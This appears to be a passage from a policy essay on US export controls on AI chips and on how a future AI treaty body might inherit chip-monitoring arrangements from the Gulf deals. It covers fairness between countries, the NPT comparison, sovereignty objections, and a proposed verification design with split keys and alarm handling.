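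Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, was left out, and its government objected. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, complained on the day of the announcement that the rule restricted some member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but under the tiers a company would have had to consider American limits before moving a cluster from Berlin to Warsaw. Switzerland was also left out, and Swiss officials raised this with the US government.

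Even countries with the same cap had reason to complain, since Malta, with about half a million people, could buy as many chips as India, with 1.4 billion. Identical limits can also be unfair, so the drafters of a treaty would have to decide whether to set limits by country, population or some other measure.

The Trump administration dropped the tiers before the main limits applied, but the rules for individual countries kept changing. The tiers had put both Singapore and the UAE in the capped group. After they were dropped, Singaporean companies could generally buy chips without a licence until November 2026. Sales to the UAE already required licences, but the Emirati company G42 has been exempt since July 2026, and no Singaporean company has a comparable exemption. If Just Security is right that Washington was partly rewarding the UAE for its support in the war with Iran, chip security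 is not the only reason for the difference.

### Washington's reasons

The American government can reply that the parties differ, first in the risk of diversion. The Commerce Department listed the five countries because it was worried that controlled equipment was reaching "entities and countries" of concern without permission, according to the text quoted in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026). Some evidence for this comes from Southeast Asia. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found unused server racks without their chips.

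The case against Brazil is weaker. Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) says Washington included the country because its data-centre industry is growing quickly and the Chinese company Huawei runs cloud services there. The US government does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips.

American policy towards China also makes the reasoning harder to follow. Ten months before the five-country rule, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review of H200 chips for China, if the sale met certain security requirements. A Brazilian company applying for H200s now also faces case-by-case review. BIS may approve far more of the Brazilian applications, but other governments would need the approval rates to judge that.

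Diversion risk might justify singling out a country, but it does not explain why an American company there should be exempt, since its chips are in the same place and smugglers could steal them too. Washington's second reason is that American courts have jurisdiction over American companies. This difference is relevant while BIS enforces the rules.

Still, an American headquarters does not guarantee good conduct. The Straits Times reports that Supermicro, the American server maker, is part of a Singaporean investigation into possible false declarations and is also under scrutiny in the United States. Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help with its investigations despite repeated requests. If that is accurate, Washington is judging Singapore partly on its cooperation while being slow to cooperate itself.

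A foreign company could also agree to face penalties, as G42 did in its agreement with Microsoft. A Brazilian cloud company could deposit money that it would lose if chips disappeared, admit auditors and have its suppliers file the same monthly reports as those of its American competitors. BIS might reasonably demand all of this, but a Brazilian company that offered it would still be ineligible for the exemption.

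Washington's third reason is that a seller may set its terms. A buyer who dislikes them can, in principle, go elsewhere. But the US government is regulating sales by Nvidia and other companies rather than selling anything itself. Exame notes that these include sales of servers that foreign manufacturers make with American technology. Countries that tolerate evasion could also face penalties beyond chips, including a lower status in the general American system of export controls, according to Correio Braziliense's *EUA impõem restrições à exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). Even if a seller has every right to set conditions, that gives the buyer no reason to accept the same conditions in a treaty, where the United States would be making promises too.

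### How the five governments responded

Whether governments would reject unequal terms is partly a matter of evidence, and so far the five have reacted mildly.

Singapore's digital and trade ministries issued a joint statement within hours, saying they were "studying the details of this new measure carefully". They were talking to affected companies and American authorities, and "exploring how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They added that they "do not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. They also promised to act against those who "flout our laws", which commits them to enforcing Singapore's law but not America's. The ministries do not call the rule unfair in the passages The Straits Times quotes, and the description of a two-tier market is the newspaper's own.

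Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was prepared for the rule, did not want the country to become a transit point for chips bound for China, and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Its raid on the Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in the year, part of an inquiry the FBI requested, did not keep it off the list. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November, three days before the announcement, that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether this was legal. Ang reports all three positions. According to The Straits Times, most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most because it has benefited most from the region's data-centre boom.

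Brazil's government stressed that the rule required authorisation and was "not a prohibition", and set up a task force under two ministers to study the effects. Unnamed officials told Folha de Pernambuco (*Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*) that Brazil might negotiate or contest the rule, but that it had not caused much concern within the government. They also acknowledged how much control the United States has over the supply of chips.

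ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, made the plainest complaint about inequality. It told Exame that the rule could create "unequal conditions of competition" with American subsidiaries, and warned that universities might find it harder to get chips. Yet ABES wants Brazil to negotiate and cooperate on export controls, which suggests it would accept monitoring on better terms. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, takes the American security concern seriously but thinks the listing sends Brazil "a message of distrust".

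These reactions show that states will put up with unequal treatment when they need chips and have few other suppliers. They are poor evidence that the same states would agree to it permanently, because a government applying for licences has good reason to be polite and the rule was only days old. The comments that governments and companies send to BIS by January should show more clearly what they object to. The Straits Times warns that the extra friction could push buyers in the region towards Chinese technology. A treaty body would then find more chips that do not appear in American records.

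### The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is much stronger evidence that states will accept unequal duties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material, while the five may keep their weapons and have no equivalent duty to accept inspections. About 190 states have joined nonetheless. India, which calls the treaty discriminatory, has stayed out, as have Pakistan and Israel. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

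The members without nuclear weapons received something in return. The treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits members to share it. The nuclear powers, like all members, also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many governments think the nuclear powers have broken that promise, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. For many members, the most valuable benefit was probably evidence that their neighbours were not building a bomb either.

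The negotiators also faced a complaint much like the one from ABES. West Germany, Japan and others worried that inspections would burden their civilian nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets, while their American competitors would avoid both problems. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, except those with direct significance for national security. The offer became a binding agreement in 1980. The IAEA has inspected only a few of these sites, since it learns little from checking a country that openly has nuclear weapons, but the offer addressed the commercial complaint and placed only a small burden on the United States.

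By comparison, the five countries in the November rule get very little. They can still apply for chips, but the United States can change the terms alone. It has not promised to limit its own training in return, and the reports go to BIS, so Malaysia learns nothing from them about Indonesia. Membership of the NPT's privileged group also depends on a public fact, whether a state had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Switzerland and Brazil have the same basic duties under the treaty, whatever their relations with the United States.

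The comparison is less encouraging in two other ways. First, most countries that joined the NPT had no plans for a bomb, so they lost little by giving up the right to one. Advanced chips are commercially useful, and a local cloud company that has to wait for licences may lose customers every month. Second, the NPT gave the main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, the same status. An AI treaty that gave the United States privileges over China would resemble an NPT that let the United States keep its nuclear weapons but required the Soviet Union to surrender its own.

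Brazil's history suggests that applying the same monitoring rules to both sides might help. Brazil long called the NPT discriminatory and refused to join it until 1998. But in 1991 it had already set up a joint nuclear inspection agency with Argentina, its former rival, under which inspectors from each country check the other's sites.

### Which inequalities a treaty could keep

An AI treaty could subject some countries to far more inspection than others without discriminating against them. For years, much of the IAEA's inspection effort went to Canada, Germany and Japan because they had large nuclear industries, not because anyone particularly suspected them. Under an AI treaty, the countries with the most chips would similarly get the most visits, and the United States would be near the top. Inspectors could also visit a country more often after chips went missing there, as long as a published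 standard determined when the extra visits started and stopped.

States without large clusters might even accept a temporary privilege for states that already have them, if they got enough in return. Guaranteed access to computing power, a vote on the rules and an end date for the privilege would be worth more to them than a vague promise like the one on nuclear disarmament. The United States could keep export licences that favour American companies, as long as those companies had the same duties to the treaty body as everyone else.

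Exempting data centres in the United States would defeat the treaty. The exemption would be unfair, and inspectors would miss many of the training runs that the treaty is meant to check, because several of the leading AI developers are American. Even if every other government accepted this, China would learn nothing from the inspections about the companies that worry it most.

Ranking members by their closeness to Washington would also give some governments a reason to leave chips off their declarations, as insurance against losing their status after a quarrel over trade or a war.

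The preference for American operators would be the easiest of these inequalities to fix. BIS could open its exemption to companies of any nationality that accept audits and enforceable penalties and whose suppliers file the monthly reports. Singapore, which is already asking for "trusted access", would be a sensible place to try this. If BIS then published how often American and local companies' records failed an audit, other governments could judge whether nationality is a good guide to risk.

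## The objection that it is surveillance on foreign soil

Even if BIS let Singaporean companies buy chips on the same terms as American ones, it would still be gathering information about buildings in Singapore for officials in Washington. A government could think the rules fair and still object to a foreign state watching what happens on its territory. How far international law supports that objection depends on what the Americans do there.

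### Making rules for other countries and enforcing them

International lawyers separate a state's power to make rules about events abroad from its power to enforce them there. The classic case is that of the *Lotus*, a French steamer that collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926. Eight people died, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer after the steamer reached Istanbul. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Turkey could do so, because states have wide freedom to make rules about events outside their borders. But it also held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Many lawyers now read the freedom to make rules more narrowly and expect a real link between the state and the events, but the limit on exercising power abroad still stands.

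The United States may therefore forbid an Emirati company from reselling a chip to China, and may prosecute the company's managers if they visit New York. But it needs the UAE's consent to send agents to Abu Dhabi to seize the chip.

American export law bases its jurisdiction on the product and continues to apply when the product changes owners. American allies have rejected this basis for jurisdiction. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that having American goods or technology did not put a European company under American authority. France ordered an American-owned factory to deliver its compressors anyway, and the administration dropped the controls that November.

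| Measure | What the United States does in the host state | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licence condition | Nothing, though it can refuse the next shipment | The buyer's, given by accepting the sale |
| Visit by an American official | Enters the building, counts chips and reads records | The host state's and the company's |
| Remote telemetry, such as G42's planned system | Nothing; it receives data that the operator sends | The operator's, unless the host state forbids the transfer |
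| Chip location signal | Sends a request over the network, which the chip answers | The owner's, if the owner knows about it; disputed otherwise |

Only a visit to the data centre clearly requires the host state's consent. Governments disagree about whether remote methods require it too. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking that state's government, if the person entitled to disclose the data agrees. Russia has refused to join, partly because of this provision. A treaty body therefore could not assume that every member would accept a company's permission to collect telemetry as sufficient.

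The November 2026 rule on remote access extends licence conditions, which otherwise look harmless by this measure, to some services that one foreign company sells to another. Suppose a Malaysian company takes over a data centre in Johor that already has 1,000 H100s and rents them all to a Chinese customer. The building, the company and the chips are all in Malaysia, and only data crosses a border, but the company still needs an American licence. WilmerHale explains that the rule covers anyone in possession of the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)".

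BIS (2026) describes this as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. That is a reasonable account of the purpose, since a Chinese company benefits about as much from a rented chip as from a smuggled one. But it doesn't settle whether owning an American chip is enough of a link to give the US jurisdiction. The European Community's 1982 argument would be stronger here, because the pipeline dispute at least concerned exported goods.

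### "One-way transparency"

Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University in Shanghai set out a broader Chinese case on 24 March 2026 in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift*. They were writing about the draft BIS rule that would have tied conditions to the size of a purchase. They knew its terms only from press reports, and they acknowledge that the US government had withdrawn it 11 days earlier.

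On Yao and Li's reading, a company that wanted more than 1,000 chips would have had to tell American officials what its data centre was for, who was renting it and how the customers' AI models were designed. The company would have learned nothing comparable in return, which is why they call the arrangement "one-way transparency". They expected officials to follow up with routine visits to inspect the servers and read the operating logs. They argue that such visits challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security, and that the data centre, though still on the host's soil, would increasingly become an American "enclave".

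The example given for this objection is Nscale, a British company that planned to provide Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The US government could have scrutinised every site Nscale built in Europe. A company in that position could refuse to name its customers and probably get no chips, or name them and lose their trust.

"Enclave" is an exaggeration. Emirati law applies inside an Emirati data centre, and Emirati police can enter it without US approval. An American officer who finds a rack missing can write a report but cannot arrest anyone or seize anything. "Judicial sovereignty" also seems the wrong term for counting chips, since the officer isn't hearing a case or carrying out a court order.

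The complaint about transparency is much stronger, and it does not depend on the withdrawn draft. According to National Law Review, BIS now expects suppliers to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks. Even if a host state turned away every American inspector, the information could still reach BIS through the supplier.

Yao and Li also describe how Washington can punish a data centre from a distance. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone who knows that a chip has been involved in a violation from dealing with it in any way. The ban covers service providers as well as users, so a data centre that broke the rules could lose repairs and technical support for the chips it already had. Legally, the United States would not have enforced anything on foreign soil, but the effect on the data centre might be close to that of a closure order.

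### What Beijing has objected to

The Chinese government has complained about hidden monitoring and about losing access to chips, and the two complaints have different implications for a treaty.

The dispute about hidden monitoring concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected risks of "backdoors", or concealed ways into a device, in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, and a few days later it published a longer statement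 that also rejected kill switches.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing had a commercial reason to make the H20 look risky because it was trying to build up its own chipmakers. But the suspicion could be effective without evidence, because an owner cannot easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no concealed function, and a government that thinks Washington could give Nvidia orders has little reason to trust Nvidia's assurances.

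The kind of location check American lawmakers want could be quite different from a backdoor. The owner would know about it, could read the software that sends the replies if Nvidia published it, and could switch the chip off. Nvidia's denial in 2025 therefore does not conflict with its decision in November 2026 to require its Fleet Intelligence tool at foreign neoclouds. Still, the regulator's complaint began with a public proposal for the same feature that verification researchers recommend. If American law makes location checks compulsory before Chinese engineers have helped design or examine them, China will probably treat them as spying equipment, and a treaty body might then have to start again with a different device.

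Beijing's response to the November 2026 rule was mostly about access to chips. On 17 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule an act of "long-arm jurisdiction" and said Washington was interfering in China's trade and technological cooperation with other countries, according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. In the published remarks, both ministries object to Chinese companies being cut off, but neither objects to inspectors, customer checks or data collection.

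Despite the anger, Trump and Xi met two days later. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Analysts told CNA that Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with its own.

China has used long-arm rules itself. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to sell certain products abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It suspended the measure a month later as part of a trade truce. Beijing evidently regards some controls that follow a product abroad as legitimate. That leaves some room for a treaty, because a government that objects to being the target of a rule may accept the same rule if it also binds its rival.

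### What a host state's consent is worth

The simplest reply to the objection is that the host states agreed. The UAE advertises its agreement through its embassy, which calls the partnership the "gold standard" for global AI cooperation and says it gives American regulators confidence in how the UAE uses American technology.

The embassy does not mention that American officials also used the phrase for the 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement, in which the UAE gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home in return for American nuclear technology. The United States hoped other countries would accept the same terms. Taiwan did, but Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains no such binding promise, and Saudi Arabia resisted one for years. The UAE's acceptance of a strict condition is therefore weak evidence that its neighbours will do the same. The nuclear deal also relied on International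 Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to check the UAE's reactors, whereas the public terms of the chip deals provide for no international inspectors.

Another doubt is whether a state can consent freely when one country controls the supply. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force. During the negotiations in the 1960s, many developing countries wanted the rule to cover economic pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. By the convention's standard, the Emirati consent is valid.

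A more useful test is whether a state could have refused and whether it got anything for agreeing. The UAE does fairly well on both counts. It had money that American companies wanted, it promised $1.4 trillion of investment, and within eight months of the first approvals it had won G42 an exemption from licensing. It also had to accept conditions, which Yao and Li say included removing Huawei equipment.

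Malaysia had far less room to refuse. Washington announced the new rule on 16 November 2026. Two days later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). When he later answered a Malaysian newspaper's questions, his ministry was still asking Washington what the rule meant. AsiaOne puts the country's data-centre investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Refusal could have been expensive, because the penalties Washington threatens for tolerating evasion include adding names to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

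Pressure has even worked on China. Under a 2004 understanding, American export officials may visit Chinese companies if China's commerce ministry arranges and accompanies the visit. Many visits had stalled by October 2022, when BIS announced that a company whose government blocked a check for 60 days would go on a watch list, and could go on the Entity List after another 60 days. By December, China had allowed enough visits for BIS to take 25 Chinese companies off the watch list. Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions and had little left to lose, did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

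Consent given in exchange for chips lasts as long as the buyer needs the seller. That may be enough for BIS, whose monitoring is meant to protect American chips and matters less if nobody buys them. A treaty body would need consent that lasts even after a member finds another supplier, so it would have to offer something besides chips, such as evidence about what the member's rivals are doing.

### Customers who never agreed

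A host state can consent on its own behalf, but many of the people whose data passes through a Gulf data centre live elsewhere. Suppose a Kenyan bank rents 500 chips in Abu Dhabi. Under G42's planned monitoring system, the bank would have to identify itself and probably its owners, and American officials might see this information, even though Kenya's government has not agreed to any of this.

The bank has probably not suffered a legal wrong. It chose to put its work in the UAE, where Emirati law applies, and its contract may permit the operator to share information. US authorities can in any case demand data from American operators under the CLOUD Act. But the bank's customers had no say in this, and a Kenyan regulator could reasonably object if their records became visible to a foreign government.

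The seriousness of this objection depends on how much information leaves the data centre. G42 could tell Washington only that it had checked every customer, and disclose the bank's name only if the monitoring system raised an alarm. The bank would then lose very little privacy. A treaty limiting training would make the problem harder, because its inspectors would need to know something about the work customers were running. If Kenya were a member of the treaty, it could at least vote on the inspection rules and receive the same reports as the United States.

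Some hosts are making promises that would be hard to reconcile with American monitoring. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law under which a foreign government could keep data in a Saudi data centre under its own law, much as an embassy is protected from local officials. Such a site would be closer to a real enclave than anything Yao and Li describe, and the Saudi government would be offering it by choice. If the United States had a right to read the site's logs, the Saudi government would have to put such customers in separate buildings or persuade them to accept the inspections.

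### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Host states can also do the monitoring themselves. On 12 November 2026, days before the American rule came out, Johari said Malaysia would legally require data centres to disclose chip imports and power use. Reuters reported the plan in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari said the government needed to know which operators and hyperscalers were behind each site. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of 117 approved projects had begun operating.

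His reason was that some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. He said American officials who wanted confirmation "can always check with the government". Malaysian officials would answer foreign officials' questions, so nobody would need to enter a building or connect to a chip.

The plan is at an early stage. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the ministry had no details yet about customers based in China and that the bill should reach parliament in 2027. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in the article, found the lack of details understandable, because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building and power and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Tan wants a secure reporting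 system that would let officials identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

The figures would also be hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that chips vary in how much power they draw and that physical audits are lacking. If a site imported 10,000 H100s, which draw about a kilowatt each, but uses only 6 megawatts, 4,000 of the chips may have been sent to China, or they may be idle because the owner hasn't found customers. An official would have to inspect the site to find out, and Johari had not said whether anyone would.

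Host ownership answers the complaint about foreign officials on Malaysian soil, and it gives Malaysia control over what leaves the country. It does less to change whose purposes the monitoring serves, because Malaysian officials would be collecting the data largely to enforce American rules. Data centres will have to declare only chips that are subject to American export controls, so Washington's list determines what Malaysia counts. An operator would not have to declare a hall full of Chinese chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that by 24 November the government was also preparing an advisory for data centres about companies that Washington had blacklisted.

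Other governments might not believe the results either. Data centres made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so its officials have a strong reason not to find problems. Johari first said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Later that month he said agencies were checking the company, and he referred questions about a police investigation to another minister. Nuclear safeguards deal with this conflict of interest by having each state keep its own accounts of nuclear material and international inspectors check them. Malaysia could keep similar accounts for chips without giving up any sovereignty, but they would be useful under a treaty only if they covered every make of advanced chip and outsiders could audit them.

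### Whether buyers turn to chips nobody counts

Yao and Li predict that American controls will split AI development into a closed camp around the United States and another that has to work independently. Enrico Chinello, an analyst at the bank Julius Baer, told The Straits Times that the market could be dividing into two ecosystems, each with its own chips. If they are right, monitoring could reduce what a verifier knows, because buyers who dislike being monitored would move to hardware that isn't in American records.

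For now there seem to be too few good alternatives for that to happen quickly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba calls its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but it also warned that the rule could affect its expansion abroad. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips overseas could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies lost all of that, they would need to increase the remaining two-thirds by half to replace it. Chinese factories would probably meet that demand before they had many chips to spare for Malaysia or Brazil.

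The Gulf deals have so far had the opposite effect from the one Yao and Li predict. The UAE accepted monitoring while turning away from Chinese hardware, and its ambassador says it is "not diversifying away" from American technology. But Washington made the removal of Huawei equipment part of the deal, and the UAE accepted these terms to get Nvidia's chips. It might not accept the same monitoring if Huawei offered equally good chips.

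China is the best example of substitution. In the weeks after the regulator summoned Nvidia, Chinese authorities reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, even though American law allowed the sales. They cited suspected monitoring, but helping domestic chipmakers was probably at least as important to them, so the case cannot show how many buyers elsewhere would switch suppliers because of monitoring alone.

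American policy may also encourage owners of Chinese chips to hide them. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made in violation of American export rules, so using them could breach General Prohibition 10, even outside China. Beijing replied that anyone who helped carry out the measure might be breaking Chinese law. In the same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project based on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. A Malaysian company that owned such chips would now have good reasons not to tell Washington or Beijing about them.

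A treaty that included China could deal with much of this by counting Chinese chips at the factories that make them. Without China, a treaty body would have to rely on declarations from buyers who had faced penalties for years for owning the wrong chip. Sales figures from the five countries in the November rule would show whether buyers are switching. Malaysia's disclosure law could have supplied some of those figures, but the planned version leaves out the relevant chips.

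## What would have to change for a treaty body to take over

To count chips of every make, a treaty body would need inspectors, equipment and records. The treaty's members could create these themselves or take over what already exists in the Gulf. The body inherits something built for American monitoring if it takes it over and can keep using it without Washington's permission. If BIS sent the body its records every month but could stop at any time, the body would have a source of data but would not have inherited anything. The United States has handed over monitoring before. From 1963, it let the IAEA take over the nuclear inspections in its bilateral agreements, beginning with its agreement with Japan.

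A treaty body would want some parts of the Gulf monitoring more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements or ways of verifying them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and five include reports on how owners use their computing power. Only two include identity checks on cloud customers, which make up a large part of the American rules. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal and sovereignty problems. A handover would depend heavily on solving those problems, which differ for legal rights of access, equipment, records and trained people.

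### Rights of access

Section 1761 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. § 4820) sets out BIS's enforcement powers. The Commerce Secretary, acting for the President, may demand records from anyone subject to the law, investigate abroad where other law allows it, and inspect goods before licensing and after shipment. The section mentions no international body that could use these powers, so a treaty inspector would have no right to enter a G42 data centre on the basis of its BIS licence.

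In the US deals, the matching duties fall on companies. G42 and Humain accepted conditions in order to buy chips, and the July 2026 rule for the UAE approves recipients by name. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that even the approval of Emirati government agencies does not extend to their contractors. If G42 sold a data centre to a new Emirati company, the buyer would need its own approval from BIS, but neither the buyer nor the UAE government would have any obligation to a treaty body. Under a treaty, the state would have to accept these duties itself and then pass a law binding every data-centre owner on its territory.

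The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also cancel its own rules quickly. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), it promised to judge foreign data centres by "detailed and verifiable criteria". About two years later it removed the programme, along with the on-site reviews that approved data centres would have had to accept. It had already used *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (August 2025) to remove Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) and the Chinese units of Samsung and SK hynix from the older list for factories in China, with 120 days' notice.

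BIS can act this fast because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual duty to consult the public on rule changes. The President only has to notify two congressional committees in advance. This flexibility helps an agency chasing smugglers, but it makes American rules a poor foundation for anyone else's rules. In May 2025 BIS said it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morgan Lewis, its head told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to. Four months later BIS issued the rule on remote access. A treaty body would need rights that neither BIS nor the host state could cancel alone.

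### Equipment

Handing over a power meter or a location server to a treaty body is easy, but a rival government such as China's might not trust its readings. If the device had spent three years in an American-run data centre, somebody could have altered its software or replaced a part. Chinese engineers could rule this out only by taking it apart, and then they might as well build a new one. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool would be harder to hand over because it is a service that runs on Nvidia's own computers.

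The designs and test results would be more valuable to a treaty body than the devices. If operators in the Gulf published how often their meters failed and how far the readings drifted, the treaty body could order better meters. But American export controls cover technical information as well as goods, so an American engineer might need a licence to explain a secure processor to a colleague in Beijing.

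### Records

Section 1761(h) requires BIS to withhold licence applications, licences and the information it gathers in enforcing them from "public disclosure" unless the Secretary determines that release is in the national interest. A treaty body is not the public, and the section does not expressly permit or forbid giving it the files. The protected information includes anything BIS obtains or furnishes in connection with a treaty, so Congress seems to have expected BIS to share some of it abroad and wanted it to stay confidential.

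The law is therefore less of a barrier than it first appears, but it does not require officials to share the information. An official who passed on a company's business secrets without legal authority could also face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. Congress could solve this by adding the treaty body to the readers named in section 1761(h). That section already lets a congressional committee with jurisdiction obtain licence files if its chairman or senior opposition member asks. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it would harm the national interest. A treaty body could work under a similar limit.

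BIS's habits may be harder to change than the law. In a case under an earlier statute, reproduced on Justia, the Commerce Department refused to reveal even the names of licence holders. The department's general counsel argued that it had promised confidentiality and that competitors could combine the names with other information. A newer provision of the US Code requires reports to Congress with the date, place and result of end-use checks, but allows the public to see only aggregate licence statistics.

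BIS also cannot hand over the customer-check records that suppliers keep under the remote-access rule. A treaty body would have to collect them from many companies, each with its own forms and lawyers.

### Trained people

A treaty body could hire people who have worked on the Gulf sites, but non-disclosure agreements and security clearances would limit what these hires could share. For example, a former BIS officer could teach colleagues how to sample racks, but could not repeat the intelligence that had led her to a particular building.

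Nationality would be a larger problem. Most people with this experience are probably American or Emirati, or work for American companies, and China would object if they made up most of the first inspection team. Engineers from Brazil or Singapore could gain the same experience only if they had access to the data centres. Their training would also have to cover verifying training runs, not only export checks.

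### Redesigning the Common Operating Picture

G42's planned Common Operating Picture would check whether American chips comply with US export rules. A treaty version would have to include chips from every country and check whether the treaty permits the work done on them.

Published designs suggest how to build a verification system. Harack and colleagues propose combining special-purpose hardware inside each data centre with a separate checking centre that both sides trust. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body coordinates verification under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Both countries may also make their own checks.

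In a hypothetical hall of 12,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, a locked recorder would collect the chip list, power and network sensor readings, and the operator's declaration of each job. Treaty staff would confirm the chips' location with their own landmark servers. The code and weights would stay with the operator, except for samples that the operator encrypts and sends to the shared checking centre. The table shows who would see what.

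| Information | Operator | Host state | Treaty staff | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and buildings | Yes | Yes | Yes | National totals |
| Power and network readings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customers' names | Yes | Encrypted copy | Encrypted copy, opened after an unresolved alarm | No |
| Code, data and weights | Its own; customers' only if they allow it | No | No; machines in the checking centre process samples | No |
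| Result: passed, failed or unresolved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The arrangement in the last row works like the green and red lights of the Trilateral Initiative, so members would have to trust the machines that produce the result.

#### Who holds the keys

The recorder needs a key to sign its readings, and would create it while inspectors from rival states watched. A second key would unlock the customers' names. If only the treaty body held this second key, a single dishonest employee could read all the names, but the host state could block an investigation if it were the only holder.

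The solution is to split the key so that any two of three holders can rebuild it. If the key is the number 7, for example, it can be the starting height of a straight line that rises by 4 with each step. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 11, 15 and 19. The treaty body, the host state and a neutral member each receive one of these points. Any two holders can redraw the line and find where it starts, but one holder can't, because any number of lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. The host and the neutral member could still open a file without the treaty body knowing, so the recorder should hold the encrypted names and log every opening.

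Nobody should hold a key that switches the chips off, because a monitoring system with that power could also be used as a weapon. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of a verification tool for enforcement.

#### Resolving a doubtful reading

Suppose the declared jobs should use 10 megawatts, but the meter shows 12. The extra two megawatts could run about 2,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would take about 15 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so the treaty body would have less time than that to find out what is happening.

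The recorder would alert the operator and the treaty staff within the hour. The operator would have a day to explain, perhaps with repair records for a faulty cooling system. If the explanation failed, the checking centre would re-run samples of the declared jobs to see how much power they needed. Inspectors would enter the hall by the fifth day and count the running machines. A gap of 20 megawatts would leave only a day and a half, so larger gaps would need shorter deadlines, and inspectors would have to live near the largest sites.

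Most alarms would be false. If the treaty covered 1,000 halls and each produced a doubtful reading on 1% of days, the staff would have about ten new cases a day. They could not send inspectors to all of them, so they would have to settle nearly every case using the operator's explanation and the re-runs.

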